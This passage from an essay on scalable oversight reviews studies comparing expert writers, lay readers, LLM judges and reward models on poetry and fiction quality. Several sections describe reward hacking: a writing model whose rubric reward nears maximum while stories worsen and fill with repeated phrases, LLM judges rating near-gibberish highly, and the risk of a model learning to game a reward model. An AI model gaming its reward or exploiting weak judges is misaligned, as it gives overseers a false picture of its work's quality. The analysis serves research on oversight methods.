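These results suggest that "non-expert" is too vague a description for recruiting people to an oversight experiment. English students or keen readers might match the experts so well unaided that assistance could improve little. Asking people how much they know may not identify such readers. *GPT Poetry* tested whether people could tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and found that participants who reported more experience of poetry did no better. But about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, so the experiment had few experienced readers to compare.

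A short screening test would work better, with candidates rating works that a panel has already rated. The experimenter should then randomly assign those with low scores to groups with and without assistance, because people chosen for low scores will tend to do better on the next set even without assistance, as bad luck caused part of the low score. A separate group of partly trained judges would also be useful, since the people who check an AI system's work in practice will often know something about the subject.

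Training the novices with expert-rated examples would spoil the experiment, because sandwiching doesn't allow expert help, though it might bring their ratings closer to the experts'. Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which five people with a background in psychology looked at drawings alongside experts' ratings of them, then rated 20 new drawings. Their quality ratings correlated at 0.87 with those of five artists. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not explain the correlation.

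### A language model ranks 90 poems

In some cases laypeople's preferences are the opposite of experts'. *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015) collected 90 short contemporary poems in three tiers of 30. The top tier came from *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, and the middle tier from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The bottom tier came from the beginners' section of a poetry forum, excluding any poem a moderator had praised.

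American crowd workers rated the beginners' poems from the forum highest for quality. On a scale from −4 to 4, these averaged 1.40, compared with 0.67 for poems from small magazines and 0.23 for those from *Poetry*. The workers found the *Poetry* poems more novel, but Lamb and colleagues think this mostly meant that the poems were hard to understand. When the researchers repeated the test with poems for children, the workers showed no clear preference for either amateur or published work.

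In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave the same 90 poems to two language models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. They had each model score 15 poems at a time, five from each tier, and list them from best to worst. They did this for 100 random batches, averaged each poem's position, and compared the resulting order with the three tiers. For quality, the rank correlation was 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The researchers compare these figures with 0.38 for the best non-expert human evaluation.

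The crowd workers' 0.38 is for novelty. Their quality ratings correlated with the tiers at −0.33, so the like-for-like gap is wider than the 0.38 suggests. Their willingness to spend time on a poem correlated with the tiers at −0.45, so reversing that ranking would have given 0.45, higher than their best result.

A correlation of 0.87 means that the model placed at least 74 of the 90 poems in the right third. The researchers in effect cut the model's ranking into thirds and compared them with the true tiers. The correlation is then 1 − D/120, where D is the sum of 1 for each poem placed one tier away and 4 for each poem placed two tiers away. At 0.87, D is 16, so at most 16 poems were misplaced.

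Much of this success could come from recognizing beginners' work. A judge who identified all 30 forum poems but guessed randomly between the two magazine tiers would misplace about 30 poems by one tier and score 0.75. Claude 3 Opus scored higher, but it also separated the forum poems from the magazine poems more widely than it separated the two magazine tiers. With 15 points for first place in a batch and 1 for last, poems from *Poetry* averaged 11.65, those from the small magazines 9.06 and those from the forum 3.33.

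The comparison with people was also uneven, because the crowd workers saw six poems at a time and filled in a questionnaire but were not asked to rank them. When the models judged poems one at a time, their correlations fell to 0.57 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.62 for GPT-4o, even though that prompt described the kind of venue each tier corresponded to.

A more serious problem is that the models may have known who wrote the poems. The ranking prompt required filenames in a format that included each poem's author and title, so the names were apparently visible. A model could have ranked a poem highly because its author was well known. The Consensual Assessment Technique requires anonymity for this reason.

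Even if the names were removed, a model might still be familiar with the poems, which had been online for about a decade. It is unclear how much this matters. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024) looked for an effect of memorization on another poetry task, but the results were inconclusive. A model might also recognize a literary magazine's style without having seen the poem. An experimenter could test this by including weak poems in a fashionable style and good ones in an unfashionable style.

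Even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict where a poem appeared. Lamb and colleagues assume that magazine editors are experts, which they admit is debatable. Editors have their own tastes, and the tiers reflect which poems they chose to print rather than a panel's ratings of these 90. Sawicki and colleagues also report ICCs of 0.90 to 0.99 when each model ranked one batch ten times. These ICCs measure the reliability of an average over repeated runs of one model, so they show self-consistency and are no evidence that different expert judges would agree.

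Both models date from the first half of 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models can probably sort these poems at least as well, since the correlation for poems judged one at a time rose from 0.34 to 0.62 over three successive versions of GPT-4. But their training data may also include more discussion of the poems. A better test would use new, unpublished poems without names, have a panel of poets rate them independently, and give laypeople and models the same batches to rank.

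Some of the poems should be by AI, because a reward model has to score what another model writes, and language models can be unreliable judges of AI writing. In *The Digital Muse* (2025), Sawicki had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o compare AI poems with human ones. Both models rated some AI poems as high as or higher than some tiers of human poetry, but they had different biases and may have favoured features typical of AI writing. Sawicki concludes that human literary experts still need to check the high scores.

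## Imitations of famous authors judged by trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had people and language models imitate the prose of 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Stephen King, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Trained and untrained readers judged the same AI texts, a comparison the poetry studies lack.

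Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, produced the human imitations. For each author, three of these writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote an excerpt from the same instructions. The instructions contained 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and an outline of what should happen in the excerpt, taken from a real passage.

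Readers then compared one human text with one AI text, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they saw only the two texts and chose the better written one. To judge fidelity, they also saw the author's own passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style and voice. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 of the 516 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The general readers were college graduates recruited online.

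The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passage used in the test. The table shows how often readers chose the AI text, in per cent. The figures for prompted models are averages over the three models.

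| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27 | 57 |
| Prompted models, fidelity | 29 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 58 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned model, fidelity | 74 | 80 |

The paper reports odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a value below 1 means readers preferred the human text. If readers choose the AI text in 30 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 30/70, or 0.43, and the human text's odds are 70/30, or 2.33. The odds ratio is then 0.43/2.33, or 0.18. For the quality of prompted text, the paper's ratios are 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. After fine-tuning, they are 1.87 and 5.42.

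Because choosing one text always means rejecting the other, this ratio is the square of 0.43, which makes a preference look stronger than it is. The trained readers chose the human text a little under three times as often as the AI text, though the paper describes their ratios as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing.

Trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted text, κ was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. For a two-way choice, κ is close to the reliability of a single judge, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough reliability of 0.68 for a panel of three trained readers and 0.62 for a panel of 19 general readers. The general readers' panel would be almost as consistent, but on average it would lean towards the text that the trained readers tended to reject.

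The results differed widely between models. On quality, trained readers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's only 19% each. General readers chose GPT-4o's text 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. A developer who relied on the general readers' votes would have picked GPT-4o, which trained readers chose less than half as often as Claude. GPT-4o's two-point lead over Claude could easily be chance, but even a tie would not have shown the developer the large difference that trained readers saw between the two models.

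### The reasons readers gave

Readers had to explain each choice in a few sentences. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analyses these explanations for the same 28 writers and an earlier, smaller sample of 131 general readers. Each pair was decided by majority vote, either of three trained readers or of five general readers. Against prompted models, the human text won the trained readers' vote on quality in 82.7% of pairs and the general readers' vote in 44.0%. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% of individual choices in the main study because a two-to-one vote counts as a full win.

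General readers mostly praised organized text that flowed well and was easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without explaining what made them so. One asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Trained readers wrote 126 words on average, compared with 79 for general readers, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery, and whether a passage explained too much.

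Trained readers often noticed the same things independently. In one outline, from a book by Tony Tulathimutte, a man agonizes over an email coming out as gay. GPT-4o, working from a prompt, compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two of them objected to the noodle and two to the tarot cards.

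The fine-tuned model then wrote a denser, funnier version full of internet slang, and all three trained readers preferred it to the same human text. A general reader found the AI's version hard to understand and preferred the human's simple language. That reader evidently wanted clarity regardless of who wrote the text, and prompted models usually write clearly.

### How close this comes to sandwiching

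Sandwiching needs a model that can do better than it does when simply prompted, and GPT-4o is a good example. Trained readers chose its text for quality 19% of the time when it was prompted and 58% of the time after fine-tuning. General readers liked the prompted version enough that a developer relying on their votes would have little reason to look for a better one.

Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o something new instead of drawing out an ability it already had, since it used on average 583 times as much text as prompting did, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. But authors with more training text were no easier to imitate, even though the amount ranged from 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens (words or parts of words). If the model had mainly been learning from the books, more text should probably have helped. With only 30 authors, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

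The study measures the gap that an oversight method would have to close, but it does not test such a method. The general readers only chose between finished texts. Nobody asked them to get better work out of the model or helped them judge it.

Fine-tuning removes most of the gap between trained writers and general readers. On quality, the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 12, and both groups now favour the AI. The remaining difference is statistically significant in the larger sample but not in the companion paper's smaller one. Trained writers now prefer the model's text to their colleagues' work, so the model's ability is no longer between that of the two groups.

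The change probably came largely from the loss of cues that trained readers had relied on. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. To measure clichés, the researchers had a language model list possible ones in each excerpt and kept those that two of the researchers independently accepted. Texts with more clichés tended to get higher AI scores from Pangram, with a correlation of 0.60. Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted texts with higher AI scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning.

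Clichés are the best documented cue, but they explain only a small part of the trained readers' dislike of prompted text. A general sameness may explain some of the rest. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes a loss of variety in theme, emotion and style to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Chakrabarty and colleagues also blame post-training for the safe, polite tone of GPT-4o's prompted texts.

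Teaching general readers to look for clichés would have helped them with the prompted texts but probably little with the fine-tuned ones. Wine tasters who rely on colour have a similar problem. But clichés are a real fault in most fiction, so a model that learns to avoid them has improved in at least one respect. The choices alone can't show how much of the fine-tuned model's success came from better writing and how much from losing the features that had identified it as AI.

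Two groups with similar averages can also disagree about particular texts. After fine-tuning, trained readers still chose the human text in 42% of the quality comparisons, and they agreed with one another more than before (κ = 0.67). General readers' κ never rose above 0.26. If the two groups preferred the human text in different pairs, an oversight method may still be useful. The researchers have published every individual choice, so anyone can check this pair by pair.

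The fine-tuned results are also less certain than the number of comparisons implies. Each author had only one AI text, which readers compared with three human texts, so one good or bad AI text affected all three comparisons. The researchers replaced outputs that copied the author or left out part of the outline, and had GPT-4o correct awkward phrasing. Results varied widely between authors. When both groups were pooled, readers chose the AI text on fidelity 99% of the time for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tulathimutte.

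### Wanting something else

One could object that this doesn't test oversight, because general readers made no mistake. They read for pleasure, and they may enjoy easy, polished prose more than difficult prose. Hunt made a similar point about wine drinkers. On this view, a model trained on general readers' votes has done what they wanted if it writes fiction they enjoy, and an MFA graduate's dislike of that fiction is just another preference.

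The wording of the quality question supports this objection. Readers were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as natural and smooth writing. General readers who chose the text that flowed better were following the instructions. Trained readers who preferred a rougher but more distinctive text may have been using a standard from their writing programmes that was not in the question.

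Chatbot requests also suggest that many people want something other than literary distinction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. Someone who wants another version of a favourite story may not care whether its metaphors are original.

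Journalists sometimes treat such preferences as a test of skill anyway. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and AI passages. According to *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the quiz told people who preferred the human writing that they were either "sharply attuned" to great writing or lucky. The post objects that this verdict reflected the newspaper's opinions more than the reader's taste.

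One reply is to ask a question whose answer does not depend on the reader's preferences. The fidelity question meets this condition because readers judge which text more closely resembles the passage on the screen. A reader may reasonably dislike long sentences, but is wrong to call an imitation in short, plain sentences the closer match to Wallace. If general readers differed from trained readers only in their preferences, the two groups should have given much the same answers on fidelity.

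With prompted models, trained writers and general readers differed by 30 points on quality and still by 22 points on fidelity, so giving both groups a fixed standard removed only about a quarter of the difference. General readers chose the AI imitation 51% of the time when they had the author's own passage in front of them, about what guessing would produce.

General readers can detect some of the difference, though. On fidelity, they chose the AI text 51% of the time with prompted models and 80% after fine-tuning, a much larger rise than on quality. If the trained readers are right, the prompted imitations were less faithful than the human ones by about as much as the fine-tuned imitations were more faithful. An unbiased judge who was less able to detect fidelity might then have chosen the AI text 35% of the time before fine-tuning and 65% after it. The general readers' actual figures are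 both about 15 points higher. They seem to have noticed fidelity to some extent but also favoured the AI text for some other reason, perhaps because it was easier to read.

This calculation treats the trained readers' verdicts as correct, and they may not be. On prompted text, verdicts on fidelity and quality correlated at 0.64 for trained readers and 0.52 for general readers. Both groups may have partly been judging which text they liked. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that trained readers recognized signs of AI writing and marked it down on both questions. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.39 for trained readers but only to 0.45 for general readers.

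The objection therefore explains much of the disagreement about quality but probably not all of the disagreement about fidelity. A stricter test would use a question with a factual answer. The experimenter could show readers one passage by an author, then a second passage by the same author next to an imitation, and ask which of the two the author wrote. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided using the authors' originals this way because readers might know them or find them online. Unpublished drafts would solve that problem, if authors were willing to share them. The test would not need experts to label the right answer, and trained readers would take it alongside general readers.

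### What the trained readers had in common

All but one of the 28 experts had completed or were completing an MFA. They were between 25 and 35 years old and lived in the United States. Their agreement may partly reflect what MFA programmes teach. Some of them raised this concern in interviews for the companion paper. One said that many students arrive having read the same books, and another compared the "homogenizing impulse" of MFA programmes to that of AI. Editors, critics and writers trained in other countries would make a useful second panel.

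The trained writers who judged the texts also wrote the human ones. They never judged their own work, but they did judge that of people with similar training, and may have liked or even recognized a familiar style. Any loyalty to colleagues can't have been very strong, since they preferred the fine-tuned AI. They received $75 an excerpt for imitation, which isn't their usual work, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that the writers may not be especially good at it. Outdoing them therefore doesn't show that a model has matched the authors it imitates.

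Every pair had one human text and one AI text, so a trained reader who recognized the AI's style could reject it without judging how good the writing was. One participant later said that "you want to always be picking the person." Adding pairs in which both texts are by people, or both by AI, would help separate judging quality from spotting AI, as would asking readers to guess the source after each choice.

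A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers discussed the results in hour-long interviews. Each had received 15 comparisons that the AI had won. In ten, another judge had preferred the AI's writing to the participant's own, and in five, the participant had preferred the AI's writing to somebody else's.

Many participants were shaken. One, who edits high-school essays and felt good at identifying AI text, called the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening." Another wondered whether their own writing would ever reach that level. A third had looked mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more original one. General readers chose in much the same way, so experts who judge quickly may not always apply expert standards.

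The writers saw only comparisons that the AI had won, so these interviews can't show that their judgment was poor. As a group, they had usually preferred the human text to a prompted model's. Reviewing only the AI's wins would probably lower anyone's confidence. This loss of confidence still matters for experiments, because experts who have just learned that they preferred AI writing may judge the next texts more suspiciously. It would be safer to collect all the expert labels before telling anyone who wrote each text.

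### Newer models

The three prompted models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison, with both trained and general readers, using models from 2026, though newer evidence covers parts of the question.

More than 86,000 people took the New York Times quiz, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of them preferred the AI text. Other quizzes have found similarly small preferences, and in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read describes a modest preference for AI output as well established among non-experts. But the newspaper had the AI choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) objects that some of the human passages were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognize one of them at once. The quiz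 also had no expert panel, so it can't show whether trained readers would still disagree.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well recent models continue stories by prize-winning authors. With the human text set at 10, the best general-purpose model, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 8.2. This suggests that special training still brings gains that prompting does not. But another language model, GPT-5.6, assigned these scores using a set of criteria. The only human judges were the researchers, who compared the trained model with its untrained version.

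Studies with human readers give mixed results. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a professional screenwriter preferred AI scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs. Choosing by coin toss would favor the AI scripts in at least 9 pairs about 30% of the time.

Avid readers, on the other hand, preferred human translations to AI ones in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), which used book excerpts about 8,000 words long. When they read closely, they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%). When they read for immersion, they chose it in 19 of 30, a sample too small to rule out chance. The MFA writers judging prompted models also leaned towards the human text. Translation is a different task from imitation, but this result is a reason to include avid readers as a separate group in any repeat of the imitation experiment.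 Longer texts would also be useful, because the AI translations varied more in quality within a book than the human ones did, and a 450-word excerpt would hide that.

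## Literary editing: experts' corrections as a training signal

When a trained reader prefers one imitation of Hemingway to another, the choice doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one or whether the reader thought either was good. Developers usually train language models on choices like this, in which annotators must pick between two outputs that differ in many ways, even if both are bad. An edit contains more information, because a professional writer who corrects a paragraph marks the faulty words and can also name the fault and supply a better version. The two versions differ only in the writer's changes, so other experts who prefer the new one must be responding to those changes.

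*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) illustrates this with an AI-written paragraph about a father and daughter who regularly eat at the same Japanese restaurant. In the original, the chef's eyes twinkle as he silently acknowledges their loyalty. The edited version cuts this and explains that they have been coming for two years, since the mother died. If an annotator had only preferred a different draft, the developer would have learned that this one was worse, but not why. From the edit, the developer can learn that the paragraph lacked a reason for the dinners and see an example of one.

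### What the writers changed

The researchers started with 1,057 published paragraphs, mostly literary fiction from the New Yorker, with some travel writing, food writing, essays and advice. They used GPT-4o to turn each paragraph into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each responded to about a third of the instructions. The researchers told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

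Eight writers, all with an MFA or studying for one, edited 200 of the responses and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the writers' roughly 50 labels into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose (overly ornate writing), poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense.

Eighteen writers then edited all 1,057 responses, assigning each edit to a category. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per response, and put only ten in the category "other". Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. All three models overused some of the same expressions, such as "unspoken", which appeared in about 15% of the responses.

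The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. Scores for the three models' original paragraphs did not differ significantly, whereas in the imitation experiment similar writers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text more than twice as often as GPT-4o's. The scores may have been too noisy to show such a difference. Most paragraphs were scored by only one writer, and one writer's median score was 7 while another's was 2. The researchers adjusted for how harsh each writer was, but that does not remove other noise.

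To measure agreement, three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. On average, 57% of the text one writer marked overlapped with text another had marked. This figure is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance. If one writer marks half of a paragraph, about 50% of what another marks at random will overlap with it. When the category also had to match, the overlap fell to 23%.

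For example, all three writers objected to comparing the numbers on a scale to "an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. One writer shortened it so that the numbers just stared back, another wrote a new image in which they barrelled over one another, and the third deleted it. Because writers can agree that a phrase is bad but disagree about why and how to fix it, an edit supplies one acceptable correction among several, and a model shouldn't be penalized for making a different one.

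### Finding a fault and repairing it

Chakrabarty and colleagues next brought back 12 of the 18 writers to test whether they preferred the edited text. The writers saw 200 sets of three paragraphs: the AI original, a version edited by a professional writer, and a version edited by the model that had written the original. Three writers ranked each set without knowing how the versions differed, and nobody judged a paragraph they had already seen. The professionally edited version came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of 1.5. The model's edit averaged 1.99 and the original 2.51.

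The writers' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.505. W is 1 when all judges give the same ranking, but three judges who rank at random will average about 0.33, so 0.505 is lower than it looks. If the figure is an average over the sets, it corresponds to a correlation between two writers of

(3 × 0.505 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.26

Agreement on the general order explains nearly all of this. Judges who shared the average ranks above but otherwise ranked each set independently would produce a W of about 0.50. The test is good evidence that professional edits usually improve AI paragraphs, but little evidence that writers agree on which paragraphs were exceptions. The judges had also spent weeks removing the same seven kinds of fault, so they were primed to notice them. Editors who had never seen the categories would be more independent judges.

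For half of the sets, the model corrected passages that a professional writer had marked. For the other half, it found the faults itself. Its edits had an average rank of 1.99 in both cases, and the researchers conclude that fixing faults limits models more than finding them does. That is the natural reading, but the ranks could also be equal if the model marked different faults from the writers and was better at fixing those.

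The models' uneven performance across kinds of edit supports the researchers' conclusion. The models could simplify purple prose and delete a redundant clause at the end of a sentence, but they mostly failed when a passage needed specific detail. In one original passage, characters have a brief rest from "the unsaid words that floated between them". The professional writer replaced this phrase with what one of them had not yet told the others, that her boyfriend was black. Anyone can learn to spot an empty phrase, but replacing it requires deciding what the story is about. A layperson who spots the phrase may still be unable to tell whether a proposed replacement is good.

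### Turning edits into a reward

A reward model can learn from these corrections. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used an enlarged set of 1,282 paragraphs paired with their edited versions, and trained on 1,000 of the pairs. Each pair gave them four training examples. In two, the model had to pick the better paragraph, which was always the edited one, with the order reversed the second time. In the other two, one for each paragraph, it had to predict the score that the writer had given. The best reward model, a small network called ModernBERT-Large trained on all 4,000 examples, can both compare two paragraphs and score a single one.

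To test it, the researchers combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 comparisons. Experts judged the texts in four of the datasets, and internet users judged them in the fifth. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge picked the text that people had preferred. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are models that reason before answering, and Pangram is the AI detector from the imitation experiment.

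| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | Pangram | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 7.5 | 25.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Longer stories (Art or Artifice) | 56.2 | 67.4 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | 37.8 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Award-winning authors and MFA imitators (Style Mimic) | 47.7 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| Internet users' votes (LM Arena) | 55.4 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
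| Average | 40.9 | 51.7 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o picked the AI text in over 90% of the comparisons with human writing, where the experts evidently favoured the human text almost every time. On drafts and edits, all three general models also scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Although the averages for GPT-4o and o1 look like poor guessing, the models applied a standard of quality that conflicted with the experts', much like the crowd workers who preferred beginners' poems. Language models that could sort poems by venue may therefore still be bad judges of AI prose.

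The reward model's lead may also overstate its ability to judge quality, because an AI detector can get every comparison in the first row right without assessing quality at all. Without that row, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, which cuts the lead from ten points to about four. The reward model's clearest remaining advantage is on drafts and edits, the kind of data it was trained on. It did no better than o1 or o3 on the only dataset with no AI text, though their scores there may partly reflect recognition of some of the famous authors rather than judgment of the writing.

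The general models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Scores rose from o1 to o3, which suggests that current models would do better, but the gain on drafts and edits was less than two points.

### Choosing among drafts

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among edited drafts. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit in three steps: list the faulty passages, rewrite each one, and put the rewrites into the paragraph. For each of 100 first drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and discarded any that the reward model scored below the first draft. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edit from those that remained, and the highest-scoring edit.

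The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Editing alone helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from using the scores to choose an edit. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could use these figures to decide when to trust the scores and when to ask an expert.

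Picking the best of 20 edits puts only mild pressure on a reward model. Training a writing model on the reward model's scores for thousands of steps would give it many more chances to learn to hack the judge, and the writers' check does not cover such training.

It is also unclear how much the scores reflect quality and how much they reflect the absence of AI habits. For a later analysis, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors to the training data, scoring each 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, scoring each 7.5. The retrained model then gave a median of 8.6 to MFA students' imitations and about 7 to the best language models' versions, and the researchers conclude that language models are "far behind trained writers." But they scored the added paragraphs according to who wrote them, so the gap partly reflects those assigned scores. In the imitation experiment,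 trained readers came to prefer GPT-4o's text after the model was fine-tuned. Running the reward model on those texts would help show what it measures, because low scores would suggest that it was detecting AI rather than bad writing.

### Reddit's taste

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the taste of a different audience, the users of a Reddit forum who write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The dataset has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to win, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

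Their best reward models predicted the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested, and 70% for GPT-4.1. General models of that generation could predict Reddit's taste fairly well without special training. Winning stories often had a surprise twist or a clever punchline, which an MFA workshop may value less than Reddit readers do.

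Fein and colleagues also tested one of their reward models on the Writing Quality benchmark. It scored 66.8% on comparisons between established authors and imitators, but between 47% and 54% on everything else. One likely reason for the low scores is that Reddit readers differ from experts. Another is that LitBench contains complete stories by people, while most of the benchmark involves AI writing. The difference in text must matter to some extent, since the model also did little better than chance at predicting other internet users' votes.

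Popular taste was hard to predict even among new AI stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. A reward model that predicts votes on existing human stories may give much weaker guidance on new AI stories.

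### Nonsense, names and reasons

Automated judges can also reward bad prose. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, then made the text stranger step by step by adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and words about the body. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void", yet the models rated them highly, even with reasoning turned on.

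Heilig published a first experiment in August 2025 and by 2026 had tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. By then, GPT had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. If so, the change did not remove the underlying tendency. Nonsense also affected judgments unrelated to style, since adding it to an argument could raise or lower the model's assessment of that argument.

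Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told the news agency AFP that the effect could leave automated processes "ripe for exploitation", for example at journals that use language models to review submissions. But he doubted that people are so different from the models. Readers may well mistake obscurity for depth, and the only way to find out is to have people rate the same texts. Trained writers and laypeople should be tested separately, since a weakness that both groups share with the models would be the hardest to notice.

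A text's stated author influences how both people and models judge it, but in one comparison it influenced models far more. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows the percentage of judgements that favoured the AI version.

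| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Correct labels | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Swapped labels | 61.5 | 64.1 |

People chose the AI version 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written instead of AI-written, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. All 13 models showed the effect. Queneau's fame could explain some of it, because the original labels named both Queneau and GPT-4. But the models showed a similar bias when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the labels credited an "award-winning AI".

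GPT-4o nearly always preferred AI text to human text on the Writing Quality benchmark. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can favour the style of AI prose when the source isn't given and still mark down anything labelled as AI-written. Hiding the source would solve only the bias against the label.

A judge may also recognize an author without being told. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts. The model identified the author or work in its written reasoning in six cases, all literature or prestigious journalism. The four literary passages it recognized averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the one it did not recognize, by James Baldwin, got 8. With so few texts, this only hints that fame raises scores.

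Moëll also rewrote five famous passages to weaken one feature at a time. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the model's scores by an average of 0.4 points, while simplifying the structure lowered them by 2.8 and flattening the author's voice by 2.3. Yet the model's written reasoning included praise for vocabulary. A layperson who learned to judge prose from that reasoning would pay attention to word choice, which hardly affected the model's scores.

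### Training a writer on a checklist

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used the kind of checklist reward discussed above for music to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction. With a fixed rubric, the model's reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories did not become steadily better than the untrained model's, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge. The model also began to repeat phrases and, in a few stories, to insert non-English words.

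The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler experiment, in which the researchers trained separate models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. On average, the models kept improving on their own criterion throughout, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. At first, improving the plot makes the whole story better. Later, the model can raise its plot score only by making other parts of the story worse, which the reward doesn't penalize.

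Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight, while the older criteria share the rest. They also replace absolute scores with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories for each prompt in pairs, and a story's reward depends on how many of the others it beats. This removes the ceiling on scores because each story is judged against the model's other recent work. Training continued to help for more than 1,000 steps.

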